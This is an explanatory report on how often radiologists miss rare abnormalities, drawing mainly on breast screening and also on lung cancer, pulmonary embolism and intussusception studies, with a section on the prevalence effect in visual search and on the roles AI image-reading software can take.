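# How well radiologists detect rare abnormalities, and what that means for automated image reading

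## What do sensitivity, prevalence and a missed finding mean?

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays, ultrasound, MRI, and CT scans, which are cross-sections that a computer builds from many X-rays. Part of their job is finding rare abnormalities, and they miss some of them. Companies have sold image-reading software since the early 2000s. The early products marked spots for a doctor to check, while newer ones use deep learning (neural networks that learn from large collections of images) to judge how suspicious a scan looks. Whether such software can find what radiologists miss, and whether it should read images without them, depends on how well radiologists detect these abnormalities themselves.

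Many of the examples come from breast screening, in which women without symptoms are invited for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The United Kingdom takes more than 2 million a year, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Nearly all of these mammograms are normal.

### One reader and 10,000 mammograms

Suppose a radiologist reads 10,000 screening mammograms, and 60 of the women have breast cancer. The radiologist finds 48 of the cancers but also recalls 500 healthy women, which means asking them back for further tests. These numbers are invented but fairly realistic. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) gives a rate of about 50 cancers per 10,000 screens in European programmes that invite women every two years.

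Prevalence is the share of scans that contain the abnormality, here 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that the reader reports, here 48 of 60, or 80%. The other 12 are misses, or false negatives. Specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader correctly calls negative. The reader clears 9,440 of the 9,940 healthy women, so specificity is 95.0%.

When abnormal scans are rare, overall accuracy mostly reflects how rare they are. The reader is right on 94.9% of scans, but a reader who called every scan normal would be right on 99.4% and find no cancers. Sensitivity and specificity therefore have to be reported separately.

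A woman who has been recalled wants to know the chance that she has cancer. This is the positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct. The radiologist recalled 548 women, of whom 48 have cancer, so the positive predictive value is 8.8%, or about 1 in 11. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity, which also counts those 48 women but divides by all the women with cancer instead of all the women recalled. The negative predictive value, the share of negative calls that are correct, is 9,440 out of 9,452, or 99.87%, so roughly 1 in 790 of the women the radiologist cleared has cancer.

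Now give the same radiologist a stream in which only 1 scan in 10,000 is abnormal, and hold sensitivity and specificity fixed.

| | 60 abnormal scans in 10,000 | 1 abnormal scan in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Abnormal scans found | 48 | 0.8 on average |
| Healthy people recalled | 500 | 503 |
| Share of recalls that are true | 8.8% (1 in 11) | 0.16% (1 in 630) |

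The false alarms hardly change, because nearly everyone was healthy in both streams. The true findings almost vanish. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general formula:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Even a reader with perfect sensitivity and the same specificity would still recall about 500 healthy people for each true case. To get back to 1 true recall in 11, a reader with the original sensitivity would have to cut false alarms from 503 to about 8, a specificity of 99.92%. So for very rare findings the practical difficulty often lies in specificity, even though the public worries about misses.

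Sensitivity was held fixed for convenience. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test for most purposes, which is reasonable for a blood test with a fixed cut-off but less safe for people. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* notes that people tend to find a smaller share of targets when the targets are rare.

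### How anyone knows about a miss

The radiologist called the scans with the 12 missed cancers normal, so no biopsy followed. Researchers have to establish by other means whether those patients had cancer, and they call the evidence they settle on the reference standard. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that this term replaced "gold standard" because the evidence is often less certain than "gold" suggests.

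For a woman with a negative mammogram, the reference standard is usually follow-up. If doctors diagnose her with breast cancer before her next screening is due, she has an interval cancer, and the programme can review the earlier images. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites a figure of 20–25% of interval cancers visible on the earlier mammogram in informed review, where the reviewers know that a cancer followed. The rest were too faint to see, hidden by other tissue, or not there yet. If the same share held for the 12 misses in the example, reviewers could see two or three of them on the earlier images. A sensitivity figure that treats every interval cancer as a miss therefore counts some cancers against the reader that nobody could have reported.

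Informed review also errs in the other direction, by making missed findings look more obvious than they were. *Errors in Radiology* (Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues, 2024) compares it to looking for Wally in the children's books: once you know where he is, you cannot understand how you overlooked him. The paper would reserve the word "error" for cases in which the radiologist had everything needed for the right diagnosis and no reasonable colleague could disagree. This report uses "miss" more broadly, for any abnormality that the reader did not report but that was on the scan, or that later evidence shows was in the patient.

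Radiologists miss findings for different reasons. The finding may be visible but left out of the report, seen but mistaken for something harmless, or impossible to see with the technique used. Pesapane and colleagues describe a classification by Kim and Mansfield, who counted 1,269 errors in 656 examinations with delayed diagnoses. Radiologists did not notice a visible finding in 42% of these errors, and in 9% they recognised the finding as abnormal but attributed it to the wrong cause. These percentages are shares of known errors, so they don't measure how often errors happen.

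### The threshold, and the curve it moves along

A reader can be more or less suspicious of a scan, but must decide either to recall the patient or not. The level of suspicion above which the reader recalls the patient is the operating threshold. An AI system typically gives each scan a score, and its maker or the hospital chooses the score above which the system flags the scan. A radiologist's threshold comes from habit and training, but it works the same way.

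Suppose the radiologist in the example becomes stricter about whom she recalls. She recalls 250 healthy women instead of 500, but finds 42 cancers instead of 48, because some of the doubtful scans she now lets through were cancers. If she instead becomes more cautious, she recalls 1,000 healthy women and finds 52 cancers. Her skill is the same in all three cases. Going from strict to normal finds 6 more cancers and adds 250 false alarms, about 42 for each extra cancer. Going from normal to cautious finds 4 more cancers and adds 500 false alarms, or 125 for each. The number of false alarms per extra cancer usually rises in this way, because the obvious cancers are found first and each further step takes in scans that look more like healthy ones.

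The sensitivity and specificity of real tests also depend on the cut-off. Monaghan and colleagues use data on PSA density, a blood measure adjusted for the size of the prostate, as a sign of serious prostate cancer. With the cut-off at 0.05, the test had a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 3%. At 0.08 the figures were 98% and 16%, and at 0.15 they were 72% and 57%.

Mammography software shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Sossavi and colleagues include a Danish simulation by Elhakim and colleagues on 257,671 mammograms, in which an AI system replaced one of two radiologists at two different thresholds. At the lower threshold, the programme would have found 5.53 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 3.36% of women. At the higher threshold, it would have found 5.13 per 1,000 and recalled 2.71%. The lower threshold would therefore have led to about 16 additional recalls for each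 additional cancer found. Reporting the results at only one threshold would leave out this trade-off.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the share of healthy people whom the reader wrongly flags (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis. Each point on the curve is one threshold applied to the same group of patients, as *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains. A useless test gives a diagonal line, and a good one bends towards the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUC) runs from 0.5 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one.

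Researchers can draw such a curve for a human by asking for a rating of suspicion instead of a yes or no. In *Bone Suppression Increases the Visibility of Invasive Pulmonary Aspergillosis in Chest Radiographs*, a study of a fungal lung infection, readers scored their findings from 1 to 100, and each chest X-ray took the score of its most suspicious finding. The area under a reader's curve is the chance that the reader gave a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one.

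The AUC is useful because it separates skill from caution, but for the same reason it leaves out things a hospital needs to know. It does not depend on prevalence, so a system with an excellent AUC can still produce hundreds of false alarms for each rare finding. It also doesn't show what threshold will be used in practice, and thresholds differ between clinics. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues collected, radiologists without AI at three American centres recalled 11.8% of women and found 5.9 cancers per 1,000, while Danish programmes recalled 2.5% and found 6.9. The women, the equipment and the way of reading differed too, so these figures don't rank American and Danish radiologists, but they do show that "radiologist performance" can mean very different combinations of recall and detection rates.

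### Three meanings of "rare"

A finding can be rare because few of the scans being read contain it. Breast cancer is among the most common cancers, yet *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts it at three or four cases per 1,000 women who attend screening in North America. This kind of rarity depends on who is scanned as much as on the disease, and the same cancer is not rare in a clinic for women with a lump.

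A finding can also be of an unusual type that a radiologist may know mainly from textbooks. Pesapane and colleagues mention dural sinus thrombosis, a clot in the large veins that drain the brain. In a Spanish survey, 73% of radiology trainees worried about spotting it on a head CT without contrast dye, partly because it is uncommon and its symptoms seldom point to it. Other head scans may have many abnormalities, so the radiologist won't expect every scan to be normal but may still fail to think of this diagnosis. Average sensitivity can also hide the problem, since a reader can have a sensitivity of 80% for "any abnormality" and a far lower one for a type that makes up a handful of the cases.

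A finding can also be incidental, meaning that nobody was looking for it. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, give the example of a radiologist who checks a chest X-ray for pneumonia, correctly rules it out, and does not report clear signs of lung cancer. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that whether a finding is incidental depends on the question the doctor asked, so a lung nodule is the target in an examination for lung cancer but incidental in one for pneumonia. Incidental findings are not rare as a group. Wolfe and colleagues cite a review that found them in 24% of a mixed set of cases, though many turn out not to matter.

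All three meanings can apply at once, as when an unusual tumour appears on a scan done for another reason, but each needs different evidence. A study of how well radiologists find ordinary cancers in screening is weak evidence of how well they make unusual diagnoses in an emergency department.

### Who reads the scan, and where the machine fits

In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. The European standard is double reading, in which two radiologists read it and a third person or a meeting settles disagreements, which is called arbitration or consensus. In Germany, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist, and the programme recalls the woman only if the examination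 still seems suspicious after the discussion.

The arithmetic shows why both steps exist. Suppose two radiologists like the one in the example read every woman's images, and every woman whom either one flags is recalled. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 4% of the cancers. They would find about 58 of the 60, a fifth more than one reader finds, but would also recall about 975 healthy women. The real gain in cancers found is smaller, presumably because a cancer faint enough to escape one radiologist often escapes the next. Christine Robinson and Norlinda Johnston, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), put it at 6–15% more cancers than single reading.

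Arbitration then reduces the false alarms. At Robinson and Johnston's unit in Northern Ireland, readers disagreed on the mammograms of 815 women over two years. Consensus meetings recalled 312 of them, and 40 of those recalled had cancer. The other 503 avoided a recall, but they probably had a higher risk of interval cancer than women whom both readers had cleared initially. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites two studies that found this difference. Double reading with arbitration thus has a different operating point from either radiologist alone.

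An automated step can enter this arrangement in three roles.

**Helping a reader.** The software marks suspicious areas or shows a score, and the radiologists decide. It can also check for missed findings after they have finished. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, senior radiologists reviewed any scan that the AI system flagged where the human readers had decided against recall. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* favour AI support for double reading, but rate the evidence as very low in certainty.

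An AI system can replace one of the two radiologists who read each scan, and a human usually settles any disagreement. In the workflows that *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* tested, the AI result counted only when it matched the first radiologist's; otherwise a second radiologist read the scan as before. A variant sends scans with low AI scores to one radiologist and scans with high scores to two. The European Commission's guidelines advise against replacing double reading with single reading supported by AI, but Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention* reports that a later Italian guideline no longer calls for two radiologists to analyse every screening mammogram.

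In **autonomous triage**, the AI system reports some scans as normal and no radiologist looks at them. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first CE mark, the certificate a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, for software that does this in breast screening. Scans that the software does not classify as clearly normal still go to at least one radiologist. The large German study behind the certificate tested AI as an aid, with two radiologists still responsible for each scan, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026).

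## How often do radiologists miss uncommon findings?

The hypothetical radiologist who found 48 of 60 cancers would be slightly below the American average. The best American figures come from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a research group that links mammography records from several regions to cancer registries and pathology databases. Without that link, a clinic may never learn that a woman it cleared went to another hospital with a lump six months later.

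Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, analysed 2.3 million screening examinations performed at Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium clinics between 2011 and 2018. A fifth used tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays taken from several angles into images of thin slices of the breast. With tomosynthesis, radiologists found 2,638 of 3,018 cancers, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and their specificity was 92.2%. They found 5.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations and missed 0.8, counting as missed any cancer diagnosed within 12 months of a negative examination and before the next one. With ordinary digital mammography, sensitivity was 87.6%, the miss rate was also 0.8 per 1,000, and specificity was 90.2%. Tomosynthesis seems mainly to have reduced false alarms, although the women who had it were at somewhat higher risk, so the two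 groups aren't strictly comparable.

*National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* (2017) covers 1.7 million Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium examinations from 2007 to 2013. Radiologists missed 0.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and sensitivity was 86.9%. Kerlikowske, Sprague and Miglioretti (2026) report in *Stable False-Negative Rates for Mammography in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium* that false-negative rates have stayed stable over time.

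Oluyemi, Grimm and colleagues, in *False-Negative Screening and Diagnostic Mammograms in the National Mammography Database*, found instead that misses rose from 0.7 per 1,000 examinations in 2010 to 2.5 per 1,000 in each year from 2020 to 2022. They used a different source, an American College of Radiology database with 32.3 million screening examinations. A radiologist who finds 5.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations and misses 2.5 has a sensitivity of 70%, rather than 87%.

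Both groups count cancers diagnosed within a year of a negative mammogram, so the difference probably comes from the data. Onega and colleagues point out that the database has no link to cancer registries. If clinics have become better at recording their patients' later cancers, the early figures were too low and part of the rise comes from better records. That can't explain why the recent rate is three times the Consortium's, though, because incomplete records should make a rate too low. More women may now have ultrasound or MRI after a negative mammogram, and cancers found this way within the year may count as misses, but this is a guess. For now the Consortium's rate is the safer baseline because its follow-up is nearly complete, although it comes from only a few regions.

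Even with millions of examinations, it is hard to measure one radiologist's sensitivity, because only about one in 150 of these examinations involves a cancer. Of the 525 radiologists in the data, only 73 had read at least 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations and found at least ten cancers with them. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, which now run to 2021, report that 94.3% of the radiologists who met those minimums had a sensitivity above 75%, the range experts consider acceptable. For a finding ten times rarer, the same check would take ten times as many scans.

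### Why European programmes report lower sensitivity

*Cross-national comparison of screening mammography accuracy measures in U.S., Norway, and Spain* (Domingo, Hofvind and colleagues, 2015) compared 5.7 million screening examinations of women aged 50 to 69. The examinations date from 1996 to 2009, and most used film.

| | United States | Spain | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.1% | 79.0% | 75.5% |
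| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 examinations | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Women recalled per cancer found | 20.3 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Usual reading | One radiologist | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |
| Period for counting misses | 12 months | 24 months | 24 months |

Much of the apparent advantage of one American radiologist over two Norwegian radiologists probably comes from the period over which each country counts misses. Norway and Spain invite women every two years and count every cancer that appears in between, which gives new cancers twice as long to grow and become detectable as in the American figures.

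The same radiologists reading the same mammograms can have a different measured sensitivity, depending on how long after a negative screen a new cancer counts as missed. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) collects results from screening programmes around the world. In Ireland, radiologists found 53.6 cancers per 10,000 screens between 2000 and 2007. Another 5.8 per 10,000 appeared in the first year after a negative screen, and 13.4 in the second year. If only the first year counts, as in the United States, sensitivity is 53.6 / (53.6 + 5.8), or 90%. If both years count, it is 53.6 / (53.6 + 19.2), or 74%. In the United Kingdom, which invites women every three years, the same calculation gives 92% for the first year and 67% for all three.

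The 90% slightly overstates the Irish readers' skill, because some of the cancers they found had been growing for two years and were easier to see than those a radiologist has to find at a yearly screen. A fair comparison would also follow American women for two years, but most of them return for another mammogram after about a year, which ends the follow-up. Domingo and colleagues cite earlier work on women in Vermont and North Carolina who were screened every two years. Radiologists' sensitivity for these women was almost the same as in Norway.

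American radiologists also recall far more women. European guidelines advise recalling fewer than 3%, while the American target in this period was 5–10%, and fear of lawsuits may make American doctors more cautious still. Part of the American advantage could therefore come from a lower threshold for recall. The Spanish figure of 79.0% may be too high, because Spain had no national cancer registry and the programme may not have heard of some interval cancers.

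More recent European figures are no higher. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast screening, double reading without AI had a sensitivity of 73.8%. An AI system with a sensitivity of 80% would therefore look better than Scandinavian radiologists and worse than American ones. Neither comparison would be meaningful unless cancers were counted over the same period for the system and the radiologists.

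### Sensitivity for other findings

Two studies from the same hospital trust in Leeds, England, give different figures for how often radiologists miss lung cancer on chest X-rays. *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes* (Bradley, Bhartia and colleagues, 2021) covered 2,129 people with lung cancer whose general practitioner had requested a chest X-ray in the year before the diagnosis. The first of these X-rays was positive in 82.3% of cases, including those where the report only advised a non-urgent follow-up, for example after a suspected pneumonia. The figure falls to 65% when counting only reports that raised a suspicion of cancer or called for urgent investigation.

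Bradley, Hatton and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating lung cancer risk from chest X-ray and symptoms*, followed up 8,996 X-rays that people over 50 with symptoms had requested themselves. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer within a year of 114 of these X-rays, and radiologists had reported 86 of the 114 as positive, a sensitivity of 75.4%. After two years there were 154 diagnoses, and radiologists had reported 97 of those X-rays as positive, so the sensitivity fell to 63.0%. Dwyer-Hemmings and Fairhead (2021), in *The diagnostic performance of chest radiographs for lung malignancy*, pooled five studies of patients with symptoms and found a sensitivity of 81% (95% confidence interval 74–87%).

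Radiologists are better at detecting a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung, when asked to look for one. The dedicated scan is a CT timed so that contrast dye brightens the lung arteries. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* covers 3,316 patients with a suspected embolism. Of these, 717 had one, and the radiologists' reports missed 60, a sensitivity of 91.6%.

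The same clot is much easier to miss on a CT that a doctor ordered for another reason, such as checking whether a cancer has spread. *When Cancer Clots*, a review of blood clots in cancer patients, gives miss rates as high as 50–79% for these incidental clots, though radiologists at one hospital were already finding 80% of them without AI. Incidental clots are not very rare in cancer patients. In *Incidental pulmonary embolism in patients with cancer*, Wiklund, Medson and Elf (2022) reviewed the images from 1,892 CT examinations and found such clots in 75 (4.0%).

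*Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* reports that radiologists at another hospital found incidental clots on 0.35% of routine scans in the last four months of 2022. A year later, after the hospital had introduced an AI tool, they found them on 0.63%. If clots were equally common in both periods, the radiologists found at most about 56% (0.35 / 0.63) of the clots present in 2022. The true share was probably lower, since the tool caught only about two-thirds of the clots on the scans it analysed. But the patients in the two periods may have differed, and the rise was only just statistically significant.

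Sensitivity is at the low end for childhood intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. Ultrasound shows the condition clearly, but a plain X-ray often doesn't. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked two trainees and one specialist to read the X-rays of 158 children, 49 of whom had the condition. The readers' average sensitivity was 49.7% and their average specificity was 77.1%. This was a reader study in which the researchers limited the number of healthy children, so it doesn't measure routine practice. However, earlier work found a similar sensitivity of 45–60% for these X-rays. An AI model reached 81.7% sensitivity and 81.7% specificity on the same X-rays, so the images contained at least some of the information the readers needed.

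| Finding and scan | Source | Size | Prevalence | Reference standard | Radiologists' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, screening tomosynthesis | Onega and colleagues | 458,175 examinations | 0.66% | Cancer registries and pathology, 12 months | 87.4% |
| Lung cancer, X-ray requested by a doctor | Bradley and colleagues, 2021 | 2,129 patients | All had cancer | Hospital cancer database, looking back 12 months | 82.3% |
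| Lung cancer, X-ray requested by the patient | Bradley and colleagues, 2020 | 8,996 X-rays | 1.3% | Hospital cancer database, looking forward 12 months | 75.4% |
| Suspected pulmonary embolism, dedicated CT | *Retrospective batch analysis* | 3,316 patients | 21.6% | Experts re-read scans where AI and report disagreed | 91.6% |
| Incidental pulmonary embolism, routine CT | *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection* | 10,411 scans | At least 0.63% | Clots reported after AI arrived | At most about 56% (calculated) |
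| Intussusception, plain X-ray | Lee and colleagues | 158 children, 3 readers | 31% (enriched case set) | Ultrasound | 49.7% |

Prevalence doesn't explain the order of these figures. Breast cancer is among the rarest findings in the table but has one of the highest sensitivities, while intussusception, present in nearly a third of the children, has the lowest. Across such different scans, how clearly the disease shows on the image and whether anyone asked the radiologist about it seem to matter more. To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers have to vary how often the same finding appears on the same kind of image.

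### How misses come to light

Researchers can use a cancer registry to find misses without rereading the scans. They match people with negative scans to people later diagnosed with cancer, and count every match as a miss. This overlooks some misses, because patients move away or die of something else before they are diagnosed. The Leeds studies, for example, counted only diagnoses at one hospital trust. These gaps make sensitivity look too high. The method also counts cancers that weren't there at the time of the scan, which makes sensitivity look too low and is probably one reason the Leeds figure fell so far in the second year.

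Breast screening registries also leave out some misses. If a radiologist overlooks a small cancer in 2022 and another finds it at the next screening in 2024, the programme records a detected cancer and no miss. To find such cases, Dutch researchers in *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* had two radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of women whose cancers were found in a later round. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* cites studies in which up to half of all cancers, whether or not screening found them, showed something on an earlier mammogram. Some of these signs were obvious tumours and others were harmless-looking spots, so half is an upper limit on what readers could have caught.

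Most findings have no registry. If a radiologist overlooks a small blood clot and it dissolves, nobody will count the miss. For these findings, researchers have to re-read the scans, which introduces hindsight bias. Houssami and Hunter describe a pilot study in which reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers called more of the earlier mammograms positive than reviewers who saw the same mammograms mixed into their routine work.

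Radiologists can judge the same mammogram differently in hindsight. Godden, Russell and colleagues, in the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*, compared nine readers' decisions at screening with their decisions when they later reviewed the interval cancers. On 85 occasions, a reader had originally passed the mammogram as normal. On 53 of these, the same reader would now have recalled the woman. On the other 32, the reader passed it again, although at least one colleague at the review would have recalled her. The study included only cancers that the review had judged visible to some degree, so 53 in 85 is not the share of all interval cancers that readers could have caught.

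Reviewers can limit hindsight bias by looking at the screening mammogram before they see the one that shows the cancer, as they did in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*. Hiding the suspicious cases among normal ones works better but takes much more reading. The hidden test may not always be the right one, though. It measures whether a radiologist would recall the woman under normal conditions, whereas an informed review comes closer to measuring whether the cancer was visible at all. The hidden test is fairer for judging a doctor, but an informed review may be more useful for judging how much information an image contains.

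Hospitals can also check reports soon after radiologists sign them. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tried this with commercial software on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. The software searched each image for abnormalities, extracted the findings from the radiologist's written report, and flagged the X-ray if the two disagreed. It flagged 5,289 (21.1%). A radiologist who worked for the software's maker reviewed these for about three seconds each and kept 47 for further review. The hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 of them as clinically relevant misses: 25 lung nodules, 6 cases of air around the lung (pneumothorax), and 4 areas of lung filled with fluid or other material (consolidation). They rejected the other 12, mostly because the finding was not clearly there.

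Thirty-five misses in 25,104 X-rays is about 0.1%, but most of these X-rays had nothing to miss. At the general hospital, radiologists had reported a nodule or mass on 552 X-rays and the check found 15 more, so by this method they caught 97%. The Leeds radiologists missed 18–25% of lung cancers within a year. Nodules and lung cancers aren't the same thing, and the patients differed. But part of the gap must come from the method, because the check could only reveal a miss if the software flagged it and a radiologist then accepted it after a very quick look.

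The 91.6% sensitivity for suspected pulmonary embolism has the same weakness, because experts re-read only the scans on which the AI system and the report disagreed. The radiologists alone found 23 clots, the AI system alone found 60, and 634 were found by both. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 60 × 23 / 634, or roughly 2, clots would have been missed by both, and sensitivity would hardly change. But a clot that is hard for a radiologist to see is probably hard for the software too. If 30 clots had been missed by both, the radiologists' sensitivity would be 657 out of 747, or 88%.

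### Misses that were visible and misses that were not

Reviewers of interval cancers usually sort them into four groups, which *Radiological features of screening-detected and interval breast cancers and subsequent survival* defines. A "missed" cancer was visible on the earlier mammogram and the reader overlooked it. A cancer with "minimal signs" had left only a slight, unspecific change. A "true" interval cancer was not visible on the earlier mammogram, and an "occult" one did not show on a mammogram even at diagnosis. Houssami and Hunter also arrive at the 20–25% missed share mentioned earlier, and they list the results of individual reviews, including these:

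| Interval cancers | Missed | Minimal signs | True interval | Occult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1,012 cancers | 23.2% | 17.2% | 48.2% | 11.3% |
| Netherlands, diagnosed in first year after screening | 31.3% | 25.7% | 43.1% | Not counted separately |
| Netherlands, diagnosed in second year | 19.1% | 20.7% | 60.2% | Not counted separately |
| Milan, 130 cancers, mixed with normal mammograms | 22% | 24% | 55% | Not counted separately |

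In a Dutch review of 800 cancers, a larger share of first-year cases than of later ones were clear misses, as expected, because a cancer that causes a lump within a few months of a negative mammogram is more likely to have been there already. American figures count only the first year, so they include fewer interval cancers than European figures, but probably a higher proportion that a radiologist could have seen.

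If the Dutch first-year shares held for the 380 cancers that American radiologists missed with tomosynthesis, about 119 would be clear misses, 98 would have shown minimal signs and 164 would have been invisible. The radiologists' sensitivity would then be about 96% instead of 87% if only the clear misses counted, or 92% if the cancers with minimal signs counted too. This estimate is rough because Dutch programmes use two readers, who may catch some of the cancers that a single American reader overlooks.

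These shares also depend on the equipment. In the Dutch programme described in *Interval breast cancer characteristics before, during and after the transition*, 49.3% of interval cancers had been invisible on the previous mammogram when the programme used film. The share rose to 65.4% in the first digital round, perhaps because readers found some cancers on the digital images that they would have missed on film, so a larger share of the interval cancers were new. In the second digital round it was 57.6%, no longer clearly different from film.

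"Invisible" means invisible to the radiologists who did the review. Software might pick up a pattern that they do not recognise, as the AI model did with intussusception, so the invisible share depends partly on who or what reads the images.

Doctors sometimes miss a cancer because they don't properly follow up a visible abnormality. *Root Cause Analysis of Patients with Pancreatic Cancer Who Underwent Imaging* covers patients whose scans in the 18 months before diagnosis had not led doctors to the cancer. The researchers judged 35% of these cases potentially avoidable. In twelve patients (26%), the radiologist had missed a visible lesion. In four others (9%), the scan showed a lesion or a widened duct, but doctors investigated it inadequately or not at all, so better image reading alone might not have helped them.

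## Why are rare findings missed more often than common ones?

Psychologists isolate the effect of rarity by showing people many pictures of the same kind and changing only how often the target appears. Most of their volunteers are students, who can search a thousand simple pictures in about an hour. A radiologist would have to read roughly 17,000 screening mammograms to come across 100 cancers.

### Miss rates at each prevalence

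In the best-known experiment, from 2005, Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School, with Horowitz and Kenner, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this tendency to miss rare targets more often the prevalence effect.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar test on 20 young adults and let half of them press a key to correct their previous answer.

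| Pictures containing a target | Targets missed, no corrections allowed | Targets missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the misses were therefore slips. People who had pressed "no" dozens of times in a row pressed it again and noticed the tool a moment too late. When they could correct their answers, they still missed 10% of rare tools and 4% of common ones. That difference was not statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out an effect. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect mattered much in radiology. Their volunteers answered in under three seconds, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

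Mitroff and Adam Biggs later studied much rarer targets using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage X-rays for banned items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Of the 78 banned items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013), Mitroff and Biggs fitted a logarithmic curve to millions of searches and found that an item's frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation in how often players found it. On such a curve, each tenfold drop in frequency lowers detection by about the same number of percentage points.

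Players may have missed the rare items because they didn't expect them or because they had too little practice at recognising them, and the game can't show which. Both problems exist in radiology. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue that can be a sign of cancer and appears on fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. So even a radiologist who finds most cancers may do much worse on a sign this rare.

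### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

People who expect few targets demand more evidence before reporting one, which is often sensible. Suppose a faint patch is ten times as likely to appear on a scan with cancer as on a normal one. If half of all scans show cancer, a scan with the patch has a 91% chance of showing cancer. If only 1% do, the chance is 9%. A reader who wants to be right as often as possible should report the patch in the first case and ignore it in the second. But in screening, a miss matters much more than an unnecessary recall, so a 9% chance may well justify calling the patient back, and readers who habitually ignore unlikely findings will miss cancers.

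Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate this kind of caution from skill. The theory assumes that every picture produces some level of suspicion in the viewer. These levels form one bell curve for normal pictures and another, further to the right, for pictures with a target. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the viewer can tell the two kinds of picture apart. Psychologists call the operating threshold the criterion, and moving it shifts the viewer along one ROC curve without changing d′.

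Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, viewers used a much stricter criterion for reporting one, with a standardised difference of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in d′, which measures how well viewers tell targets from non-targets, was 0.13, and its interval (−0.11 to 0.37) included zero. The shift in criterion did not differ reliably between professionals and novices, or between medical images and most other pictures.

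Viewers may also give up sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that the time people took to answer "no" changed with prevalence, while the time they took to find a target did not. They proposed that rarity affects both the criterion for judging each object and a "quitting threshold", which determines how long a person searches before answering "no". In eye-tracking work described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people looked at fewer objects per picture as targets became rarer, which supports the idea that they quit earlier. But early quitting may not explain every kind of search, since *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects it for moving displays.

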